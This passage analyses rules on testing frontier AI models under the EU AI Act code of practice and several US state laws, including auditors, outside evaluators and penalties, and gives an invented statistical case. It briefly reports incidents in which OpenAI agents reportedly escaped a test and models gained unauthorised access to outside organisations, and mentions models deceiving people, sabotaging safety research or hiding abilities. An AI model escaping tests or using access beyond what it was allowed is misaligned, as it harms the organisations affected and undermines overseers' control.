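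The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compares the published practices of eight companies with Appendix 3.2 in *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). These practices include flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in hacking tests, and scoring that counts a task as solved if any one of five attempts succeeds. Outsiders can also use the appendix to assess companies that have not signed the code, as the institute does with Meta and three Chinese developers.

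### People, time and outside evaluators

Appendix 3.4 covers evaluators and the resources they need. Its example qualifications include a doctorate or equivalent experience relevant to the risk, three years of work in a related field, or having designed a widely used evaluation method. Teams should have access, where appropriate, to the model's internal workings and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The second provision goes further than SB 1047, which left the testing of unguarded versions to the developer's judgement. The appendix suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. The trial by Hong and colleagues took about twice as long, not counting analysis.

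Appendix 3.5 also requires independent external evaluators to carry out their own evaluations to the same standards. One of the code's two exceptions applies if a provider has searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. The provider may then go ahead without one, but must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

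The other exception covers a "similarly safe or safer model". The provider compares its new model with an older reference model. The new model qualifies if it raises no materially different risk scenario, has no known feature that would materially increase the risk, and scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The code doesn't name the benchmarks but requires them to be light-weight and at least state of the art. SB 1047's first draft used nearly the same comparison to exempt models from detailed testing.

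This exception is broad because many models can serve as the reference model. Any model that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025 qualifies, even if it never went through the code's assessment, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This should make little difference to the most capable new models, which usually score higher than their predecessors, but it could excuse a series of smaller models from outside evaluation.

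### The numbers in the code

The table lists the chapter's main figures related to testing. They cover time, people and paperwork, and none is a test result.

| Subject | Figure | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Time for an evaluation team | At least 20 business days | Example, appropriate for most risks and methods |
| Evaluators' work experience | Three years | Indicative; other qualifications count |
| Public call for outside evaluators | 20 business days | Example of a search effort |
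| Random samples of a model's inputs and outputs sent to the AI Office | Five from each relevant evaluation | Minimum |
| Updated report on a provider's most capable models | Every six months | Required, with exceptions |
| Keeping a detailed description of the evaluations | 10 years after release | Minimum |

The random samples can help explain a model's score. A score of 30 per cent on a hacking benchmark does not show whether the model lacked the ability, refused to try, or lost access to its tools because of a software fault, but an expert who reads five complete attempts can often tell. The provider sends the samples to the AI Office with a report that must contain all relevant results and describe how the provider scored each test and elicited the model's abilities. SB 53 requires only a summary.

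The provider must update this report if something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The code's examples include a material improvement in evaluation methods. This keeps the "state of the art" up to date for a model already on sale. If researchers publish a much better test for sabotage, a provider may have to reassess an older model without any instruction from the AI Office.

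### What changed between the drafts

The code became shorter during drafting and lost some of the features that would have made compliance easier to check. The second draft, of December 2024, attached key performance indicators to its measures, which were concrete signs a regulator could use to judge whether a company had carried them out. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, removed the indicators, with none expected in the final version, and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. The number of commitments for models with systemic risk fell from 16 in that draft to ten in the final chapter.

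The final code has fewer commitments but not always fewer duties, because the drafters moved some of the content. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a template framework based on the third draft, in which safety margins came under the standards for evaluations. In the final code, they are part of the decision on whether the risk is acceptable. METR (2025) revised the template in August and replaced the section on "safely derived models" with one on similarly safe or safer models. The final term is wider, because a model can qualify without being derived from the older model.

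### Who signed and who refused

By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes the company as saying it "supports AI safety". xAI objected to other parts of the code, particularly those on copyright, and must show by other means that it complies with the Act's copyright and transparency rules.

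Meta is the most prominent company to have refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Google signed, but warned that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either. Companies that have not signed must still comply with Article 55 if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU.

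### Enforcement since August 2026

The testing duty began to apply on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's availability (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Article 101 caps fines at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far above New York's highest penalty.

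Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself when a provider's documents are not enough to show whether the provider has complied, or when the Commission wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The panel has 60 members, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Act does not prescribe which tests the Commission must use, so a provider could learn what the Commission considers state of the art by seeing how it tests the provider's own model.

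So far the Commission has mainly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 and says that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. It describes one set of requests on safety, security, independent external evaluations and post-release monitoring, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, on copyright and training data.

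The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the part of the Act on AI systems, companies may decline to answer a simple request. But requests about general-purpose models are made under Article 91, and companies can be fined for not complying with them.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests covering security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account of Euronews reporting, names OpenAI and Anthropic as the recipients. It links the requests to incidents in the summer when the companies' models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, including Hugging Face. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient. Virkkunen's description matches the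 August safety requests, so she may have been referring to the same letters.

Euronews also reported that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. It may not, partly because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the OpenAI agents escaped from a test. But signatories to the code have agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. The Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92 or a fine under Article 101.

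### Objections to a duty without a standard

A provider facing a fine could argue that it cannot breach a duty to follow protocols that do not exist. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, gives this argument some support. It reports that the lack of technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities can lead outside assessors to design their research inconsistently. Two competent teams might therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, and Article 55 does not determine which team followed the right protocol.

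Annex XI requires providers to report on their evaluations even when no public protocol is available, and adversarial testing does not need one. A provider that ran no tests, or used only a benchmark on which every recent model scored nearly 100 per cent, could hardly use the absence of a standard as a defence. It would have a much better case if it had given its model ten attempts at a task when some specialists would have allowed fifty, and disputes over choices like this are likely to be more common.

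The code reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is a legal study of Commitment 8 alone, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It analyses the wording, context and purpose of the commitment's three measures and turns the first into a checklist, even though that measure already describes in some detail an arrangement that the AI Office will presume to be sufficient. Appendix 3 has no such arrangement for evaluations, and terms such as "high scientific and technical rigour" leave at least as much to interpret.

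### Too detailed or too loose?

Kaplan's complaint that the code goes far beyond the Act is partly right about testing. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, while Measure 3.5 requires providers to give an adequate number of them free access to models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. However, Recital 114 of the Act refers to evaluating models before their first release and, as appropriate, to independent external testing. The code adds a procedure for this. A company that objects to the procedure can comply by other means, and the code also allows more efficient methods that achieve equal or better results.

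According to Bertuzzi, the US administration made a different complaint, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Companies can refuse, as Meta did, but the prospect of closer scrutiny and larger fines still puts pressure on the others to sign, so the code is not fully voluntary.

Some civil-society groups thought the drafts were too weak. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, left the drafting process in 2025, complaining that the third draft did too little about threats to reliable information. That draft had a short list of risks that every signatory must assess and a longer list of others to consider. The final code still names only four risks that every signatory must assess, but signatories must also search for other systemic risks, drawing on a list of examples that includes risks to democratic processes and freedom of information. After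 this search, a provider can conclude that none of these other risks is systemic for its model.

Another objection to the text is that providers make most of the choices that determine how hard a test is. They write the scenarios, select the methods and define the tiers. Their reports need not reach the AI Office until the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts that the provider is acting in good faith and has sent an interim report. The Office therefore has little chance to object to a weak test before the public can use the model. The exception for providers that cannot find an outside evaluator may also apply often, since the Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can do this work.

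Measure 10.1 partly addresses this objection. A provider that relies on a state-of-the-art method to show that it has followed the code must be able to justify that choice to the AI Office on request. A provider that set a low tier or assumed a weak attacker would have to defend the decision in writing to a regulator that can run its own tests. No American state gives its attorney general a comparable power over the choice of method.

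A statement published with the final chapter, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, acknowledges "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but calls the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. The Act does constrain the code, because it does not require providers to get approval before release and a voluntary code could not add that requirement. Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on technology and security, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. Both judgements date from July 2025, more than a year before the AI Office could demand to see a provider's tests.

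## Bringing in outside evaluators and auditors

Suppose a company's framework promises that, before each release, it will give the new model ten attempts at every task in a hacking benchmark. An outside evaluator would get access to the model, run the tasks and report a score. An outside auditor would get access to the company's records and check whether its staff ran the benchmark, allowed ten attempts and finished before the release date. The company could pass the audit even if the evaluator found the model dangerous, or fail it with a harmless model.

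Evaluators and auditors need different skills. An evaluator has to know enough about hacking or virology to draw out what a model can do, while an auditor has to trace a decision through a company's records. Statutes tend to use the same words for both. SB 315 requires a developer to describe how it uses "third parties" (evaluators) to assess catastrophic risk, and to hire a "third party" (an auditor) each year to audit its compliance. The table lists the two roles separately.

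| Measure | Outside evaluation of the model | Outside audit of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Not required | Required yearly from 2026 |
| SB 53 | Disclosure only | None |
| RAISE Act, first version | Not required | None |
| RAISE Act as amended | Disclosure only | None |
| SB 315 | Disclosure only | Required yearly from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Required of the code's signatories, with exceptions | Not mentioned in Article 55 |
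| SB 813, California | Voluntary | Voluntary |

None of the American measures in the table requires a developer to let outsiders test its model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the July 2025 draft of SB 53 would at least have limited how far a developer could use contracts to stop the organisations assessing its risks from taking information to the attorney general. The legislature dropped that clause along with the protection for contractors.

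### The yearly audit in Illinois

SB 315 requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2028. A company that becomes large after that date has 90 days to hire one. The Illinois General Assembly's text sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and must have experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. However, the audit clause does not expressly stop an auditor from reviewing its own work, so an organisation that tested a model for a developer could perhaps later audit that developer and have to decide whether its own tests had fulfilled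 the framework.

The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can also impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on company premises and restricting notes and copies. These rules are sensible for a file on nerve agents, but an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to show later how it reached its conclusions. The Act does not specify whether "materials" include the model itself. If the records of a test looked doubtful, an auditor could argue that it needed the model to rerun the test, and the developer could answer that logs are enough to check compliance.

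The auditor must sign a report that covers:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the Act on frameworks and transparency reports;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and ways to improve the developer's processes for ensuring compliance;
- the developer's internal controls (its own checks on its staff), including whether it has given senior people the power to enforce them;
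- how the auditor worked, what kind of information it reviewed, who took part, and any conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may still redact the report if either office asks to see it, so an enforcer would have to get the rest through an investigation. The legislature seems to have expected this to happen sometimes, because it exempted unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers held by the state from public records requests.

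An Illinois audit could also have consequences in other states. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that developers use the time before 2028 to work out how an Illinois compliance programme could fit with any they may already have for California and New York. Many will presumably publish one framework for all three states. If an Illinois auditor then reports that a company skipped a promised test, California's attorney general can read the report, and SB 53 also requires the company to follow that framework. A developer therefore has good reason to argue with its auditor over whether a deviation is "material". The audit might never happen if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, because that bill targeted the Illinois statute.

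### Whether the auditor may judge the tests

Illinois's SB 315 calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". SB 1047 used almost the same words, but its auditor would have had a much larger job, because the corresponding section required a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate the risk, and it prohibited release at an unreasonable risk. An auditor could not have reported on compliance with that section without judging whether the tests were good enough. The section in SB 315 mainly requires the developer to publish a framework, follow it and report on each model, so an auditor can find full compliance without considering whether the tests measure anything useful.

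The clause on recommendations has the same limit. An Illinois auditor must suggest how the developer could improve its processes "for ensuring compliance", which covers a missing sign-off but probably not an outdated biology benchmark. The Act does not forbid the auditor from criticising the benchmark, but the developer hires the auditor and negotiates the contract, and it may not want to pay for opinions that the law does not require.

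An auditor may have to examine the quality of a test because of another duty in the same section, which bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Suppose a company announces that its new model gives novices no dangerous help, and its only evidence is a trial too small to detect a doubling of their success rate. To decide whether the announcement was misleading, the auditor would have to consider what the trial could show. The company could reply that it spoke in good faith and that its statement was reasonable in the circumstances, which the Act accepts as a defence, but the auditor would still have had to examine the test.

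### The audits that California gave up

SB 1047 would have started yearly audits on 1 January 2026 and given the state more control over them than Illinois has. In AGORA's copy, the auditor had to report any non-compliance it identified, not only material instances, and could not knowingly make a material misrepresentation in its report. The attorney general could see the unredacted report on request. Auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke the rules would have faced civil penalties of up to $10 million in total for related violations.

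The bill also directed California's Government Operations Agency to issue binding rules for these audits by January 2027 and to renew them every year. The rules had to protect the audits' integrity, independence, efficiency and effectiveness, and be consistent with federal guidance. They would also have needed approval from a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the AI industry, the open-source community and experts on weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity. Auditors would thus have had to follow the state's rules, while developers would only have had to consider its guidance on testing their models. The first audits would have come due a year before the rules, so the first auditors would have had to rely on what the bill called "best practices for auditors".

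When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added audits to SB 53 in July 2025, it set the start at 2030 to give what it called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The clause lasted less than two months, and in its September analysis the committee listed its removal first among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Illinois chose 2028, which gives the industry two years less than the California committee thought it needed.

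### SB 813 and private verifiers

California returned to the subject in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 deals with the organisations that might assess AI systems, and AB 1405 requires auditors to register.

SB 813 began as a plan to let private bodies certify AI models as safe and to give their developers legal protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the March 2025 version as giving civil immunity for harms caused by a certified model. The next version, according to the legislative summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), replaced immunity with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a person injured by a certified model would have had to disprove. Either version would have let private certifiers decide, for most practical purposes, what counted as adequate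 testing. Developers would also have had reason to seek the certifier with the easiest tests, although the attorney general would have set minimum requirements for certifiers' plans.

Legislators dropped the presumption in January 2026. By the summer, the bill would have had a state commission write standards for auditors to apply, with minimum standards based on California law and advanced standards reflecting emerging best practice. This plan, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described in its analysis of the bill, would have brought California closer than any other state to an official definition of good testing. Amendments in August removed the commission and its standards.

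The law that Newsom signed, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. Applicants must submit the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use. The agency must consider, among other things, whether an applicant has expert staff, manages conflicts of interest, and can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable methods for doing so. The agency can suspend or end a designation, for instance if an IVO fails to follow appropriate standards or misrepresents its work.

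Private bodies therefore propose the tests, and the state decides whether those bodies are competent. The law sets no pass mark and does not require IVOs to use the same benchmark, so one might approve a model that another would fail. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of its standards and methods, which would let legislators compare IVOs, though each can redact trade secrets. The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

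A developer gains little legal benefit from hiring an IVO. Nobody has to use one, and a favourable assessment is not state approval. If somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court might well have admitted that evidence without the clause. The clause also covers an audit whatever it found, so an injured person could cite one that found serious faults and ask why the developer had not corrected them. Because the August amendments removed the official standards, it is unclear which standards the law "identifies". The agency must consider existing standards when it writes its criteria, but the text does not require it to adopt any for audits.

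A hospital or bank choosing between two models might prefer the one that a state-designated independent verification organization (IVO) has examined, and an insurer might charge that model's developer less. Both benefits will depend on how demanding the agency's criteria turn out to be.

BSA, a trade association for software companies, argued in August 2026 that the scheme was premature because California has no general requirement for private companies to have their AI systems audited, and its legislature has not decided which uses need outside verification or what an audit should examine. The last point is a fair criticism of the final text. But if a state doesn't identify competent auditors until it requires audits, it will have the problem that led the SB 53 committee to propose 2030. The scheme is also voluntary, so developers who think it is premature don't have to take part.

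Senator McNerney's office calls SB 813 the first such AI safety law in the nation. That is doubtful, because LegiList's *HB 797* (2026) shows that Virginia enacted a framework for independent verification organisations in April 2026.

SB 813 also mixes up evaluators and auditors. It defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law. But an IVO must show an evaluator's expertise, in assessing a model's risks and choosing the metrics, and under a later clause it does not have to conduct compliance audits. An organisation that only tests models could probably qualify as an IVO. The legislature may have wanted this, but the definitions make it hard to be sure.

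### AB 1405 and the register of auditors

AB 1405 regulates auditors but does not require anyone to have an audit. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to submit a standard operating procedure that cites any standards they apply and explains the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate or reliable. There is no examination, and the agency must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

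AB 1405's rules on reports are in some ways better than those in Illinois. A registered auditor must describe the limits of its audit, including anything within its scope that it did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access it had. If a developer refused to show the logs of a biology trial, the auditor would have to disclose that gap in its report to the developer. The Illinois law requires an auditor to describe its method and the kind of information it reviewed, but not what it did not see. But unlike the Illinois law, AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report.

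AB 1405 also bans auditors from reviewing their own work, including any assessment they materially designed or carried out for the company. An organisation that had tested a developer's model could not audit whether those tests complied with the developer's framework. Auditors also cannot assign anyone to an audit who worked on its subject at the developer in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final text bars them only from seeking or accepting one while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could join the developer soon after it ends.

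The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and reports if they follow their own profession's standards and cover the required subjects. Complaints about them go to the California Board of Accountancy.

AB 1405 may not govern Illinois audits conducted in California. It covers audits of controls that are "necessary for compliance with state law", which in a California statute usually means California law. It also exempts audits required under other statutes that take effect before it does, and the Illinois duty begins a year before the register opens. But AB 1405 might require some red-teaming firms to register, even if they have never thought of themselves as auditors. If a company promises in its SB 53 framework to filter weapons questions, a firm it hires to attack that filter is arguably assessing a system the company needs in order to comply.

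### Who could do the work

No official count of qualified auditors exists, and the dates in the statutes suggest that states do not expect many soon. The first Illinois audits can begin on 1 January 2028. California has until that day to publish its criteria for IVOs, and another year to open its register of auditors. A developer looking for an Illinois auditor in 2027 will therefore probably have no official list to consult. Some firms already sell AI audits. Werner (2025), in *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*, reported that his company, one of these firms, strongly supported an early version of AB 1405, though it had an obvious interest in a register of auditors. Auditing a company's hiring software also does not prepare a firm to audit a trial on making viruses.

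Illinois will need only a few auditors at first, because the duty falls on companies rather than models, and probably no more than a dozen companies both train models above 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in revenue. Finding firms with the right staff is harder. Many specialists in frontier safety work for the developers, and others work for the few organisations that test models. If those organisations cannot audit their own tests, each one that becomes a developer's evaluator drops off the list of possible auditors. Illinois does not expressly require this separation, but an auditor that followed ordinary professional rules on independence would probably observe it. Accounting firms have the staff to check records and could hire specialists, which may be one reason California allowed for them.

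Overseeing auditors also costs money. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) cites a Government Operations Agency estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for the version of the bill then before the legislature. Registration fees may cover the cost of the final scheme, but with few auditors to share it, the fees could be high.

None of the state laws names an auditing standard for frontier AI. SB 315 uses the phrase "generally accepted auditing standards", which normally refers to the rules American accountants follow when auditing financial statements. Those rules offer little guidance on testing a model's hacking ability. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages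 AI, and companies can already be certified against it. An auditor could use it to examine who approves a release and how the company records its decisions, but it does not prescribe how to test a model's knowledge of weapons.

### What an audit is worth

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move beyond relying on documents that developers write themselves. An audit makes the most difference when a company has made precise promises. If a framework promises a laboratory trial with at least 100 participants and only 60 take part, the public may never learn of it, because the transparency report only has to include a summary. An auditor can find the shortfall by counting the consent forms. Knowing this, a company will be less likely to cut corners to meet a launch date, and its staff will have a better argument for refusing when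 a manager asks them to.

An audit adds much less when the framework is vague, and expecting an audit gives companies another reason to keep it vague. A clean report on a framework that promises only "appropriate evaluations" could also mislead the public, who may think it means the model is safe. Accountants' professional standards partly address this. When accountants report on something other than financial statements, they must use criteria that are relevant, objective, measurable and complete. An accountant who applied this strictly could refuse to give an opinion on whether a developer's evaluations were "appropriate". Illinois would then have a published report showing that nobody could check the promise, which would put some pressure on the developer to rewrite it. But a developer could avoid this by choosing an auditor that is not an accountant.

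The developer pays the auditor, and the market has perhaps a dozen customers, so losing one would hurt the auditor's business. SB 315 and SB 813 ban payment that depends on the result, and AB 1405 requires auditors to be independent of the companies they audit, but none of the three laws stops a developer from hiring a more agreeable firm the following year. Accounting has had this problem on a much larger scale. In 2000, the year before it collapsed, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors of public companies from selling them many other services and by creating a board that regularly inspects the auditors' work. AB 1405's ban on self-review partly addresses the same conflict of interest, but no similar board inspects AI auditors. California's agency may investigate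 a registered auditor only after someone reports a violation, and the Illinois audit clause provides for no inspections. SB 1047 would have come closest to the accounting rules, with binding requirements for independence and penalties for the auditors themselves.

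## Judging whether a developer has met the duty

An Illinois auditor will work from a company's own records, but an attorney general starts with what the company has chosen to publish, usually a framework and a transparency report, and has to decide whether those documents justify asking for more. SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws already in force, so the steps below follow its text as AGORA reproduces it. The steps should also work in New York and Illinois, whose framework duties are nearly the same.

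### Four steps for an enforcer

The enforcer first needs the framework that was in force on the day the company released the model. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its framework but does not expressly require it to keep old versions online, so a careful enforcer would save a dated copy of each one. The release date can also be disputed. A preview for paying customers is probably a deployment, while a month of testing by an outside laboratory is not. Promises about internal use apply before release, so the enforcer may need two versions of the framework for one model.

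The next step is to list the testable promises. A promise is testable if an outsider with the company's records could tell whether the company kept it. For example, "We will run a trial with novices before release" is testable, but "we take biological risk seriously" is not. If a company promises extra safeguards when a trial gives a certain result, it has implicitly promised to run the trial, and the enforcer also has to know which figure counts as the result. It is best to write down the most natural reading of each promise before looking at any results, because afterwards people will tend to prefer the reading that suits them.

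The enforcer then compares the list with the transparency report. If the report omits a promised test, the company may have skipped the test or just written a short summary. The omission justifies asking the company about it, and issuing a subpoena if the answer is poor. SB 53 does not require developers to keep detailed test records, so the company may have little to hand over.

The last step is to look for false statements. Section 22757.12(e) prohibits every frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an executive's honest statement could still violate the ban if the executive never asked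 to see the test results. The ban covers blog posts and interviews as well as the documents that the Act requires, and a true statement can violate it by leaving out enough to mislead.

### Penalties and enforcers

California's penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), allows up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large developer can incur a penalty in four ways:

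- failing to publish or send a compliant document;
- making a prohibited false statement;
- failing to report a safety incident;
- failing to comply with its own framework.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Private parties cannot sue under the Act over noncompliance, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The penalty clause also covers only large developers, so a smaller company that lies about the dangers of its frontier model breaks the law but faces no penalty under this section.

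The clause does not define what counts as a single violation. A company that skips a promised test and then announces that it followed its framework has arguably committed two violations, for a maximum penalty of $2 million. A company with $800 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about 22 hours. The clause provides only for monetary penalties, so an attorney general who wants a court to order a new test or stop a release has to use another law.

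Once New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, the attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. In Illinois, no company can breach the framework duty before 2028.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer had revenue of $800 million last year and trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a large frontier developer. In its framework, it promises to add extra safeguards before release if novices using the model succeed at a laboratory task at least twice as often as novices in a control group. The developer recruits 80 novices and gives the model to half of them. Twelve of the 40 with the model succeed, compared with eight of the 40 without it, and the developer releases the model without the extra safeguards.

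The success rates are 30 and 20 per cent, so the ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.20 = 1.5. To estimate how far chance could have moved that figure, statisticians usually work with its natural logarithm (ln):

- ln 1.5 = 0.405
- standard error = √(1/12 − 1/40 + 1/8 − 1/40) = √0.158 = 0.398
- 95% range of the logarithm = 0.405 ± 1.96 × 0.398 = −0.374 to 1.185
- 95% interval for the ratio = 0.69 to 3.27

The results are therefore compatible with a model that somewhat lowers novices' success rate and with one that triples it. The company's limit of two lies well inside the interval. If the model raised the success rate from 20 to 40 per cent, a trial of this size would show a ratio below two nearly half the time. At the success rates observed in the trial, the company would have needed about 294 people in each group to bring the top of the interval below two.

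If the training had cost more than $100 million, SB 1047 would have covered this model, and a court would have asked whether the company took reasonable care. The company used a control group and set its limit in advance, which competitors might not have done. But its trial was about half the size of the one by Hong and colleagues, which was itself too small to settle much. The court might have cared more about the safeguards than the trial. If they were cheap, a sensible company might have added them without waiting for proof that the model doubled anyone's chances. The bill's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk would also have applied, with the ratio as one piece of evidence. Unless the release had caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could have sought an injunction but not a penalty.

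Under SB 53, the company probably complied with its framework. It ran the trial, and the result of 1.5 was below the limit of two. The attorney general could argue that the promise concerns the model's real effect on novices, not the figure in one small trial, but the company can point to the framework's wording, which doesn't include a margin for error.

The greater risk lies in how the company describes the result. It could accurately write "Twelve of 40 succeeded with the model and eight of 40 without it, below our limit", but not "Our trial showed that the model does not double novices' success rate", because the trial did not establish that. If the company's own statisticians had calculated the interval, it would struggle to argue that the second statement was reasonable. The penalty could reach $1 million, and it would be for the statement in the system card, not for releasing the model.

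Under Illinois's SB 315, the analysis from 2028 would be much the same, except that an auditor could examine the trial records. Four more successes among the people with the model would have raised the ratio to exactly two, so the auditor should ask how the staff classified doubtful samples and whether the company defined success before the trial began.

Under Article 55, the Commission could ask whether a trial with 80 people reflects the state of the art, regardless of what the company's framework promised, because the model is large enough for the Act to presume systemic risk. By the usual approximation, the trial had about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the model doubled the success rate from 20 to 40 per cent. Researchers often aim for an 80 per cent chance, which would have required about 80 people in each group. The company could answer that novice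 trials are expensive, that this was only one of its evaluations, and that larger trials are rare.

If the company had signed the code of practice, it would also have to explain its safety margin. Releasing the model with an interval that extended to 3.3, above the limit of two, suggests that it left no margin. The maximum fine would be about $24 million, or 3 per cent of its turnover.

If the framework instead says only that the company "considers" trials with novices when it decides on safeguards, SB 53 would require the company only to consider a result such as 16 successes out of 40 with the model. The company might not even have to run the trial, since "considers" could mean considering whether to run one. The attorney general could ask for minutes showing that the company considered the matter, or challenge the framework for having no threshold. An Illinois auditor would probably accept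 the minutes as sufficient.

The change would have hurt the company under SB 1047, which required a protocol clear enough for outsiders to check, but it would make little difference under Article 55. A signatory to the code could not rely on such a sentence, because the code requires it to define measurable tiers of risk.

### The first complaint about a framework

A dispute over wording like this arose in the first months of SB 53. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes it as the company's first launch treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the level at which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires more safeguards. It adds that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. OpenAI disclosed this limit in its tests, as Anthropic did the same month with its saturated cyber evaluations, although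 SB 53 does not require such disclosure.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California law. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that a High rating in cybersecurity also required safeguards against the model itself going rogue, for instance by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before release.

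OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the system card, where it had tried to clarify that the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone on long tasks.

SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project, since OpenAI wrote the framework. But courts hesitate to impose a penalty when a company had no fair notice of what the law required, and OpenAI could reply that it had followed an honest reading of its own document.

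A company that clarifies its framework in a system card on the day of release creates a problem, because it is in effect asking the enforcer to interpret an old promise using a new document. If the explanation narrowed the promise, it may have been a material modification, which the company should have published as one. If it only recorded what the company had always meant, internal documents from before the release should show that, and the enforcer could subpoena them.

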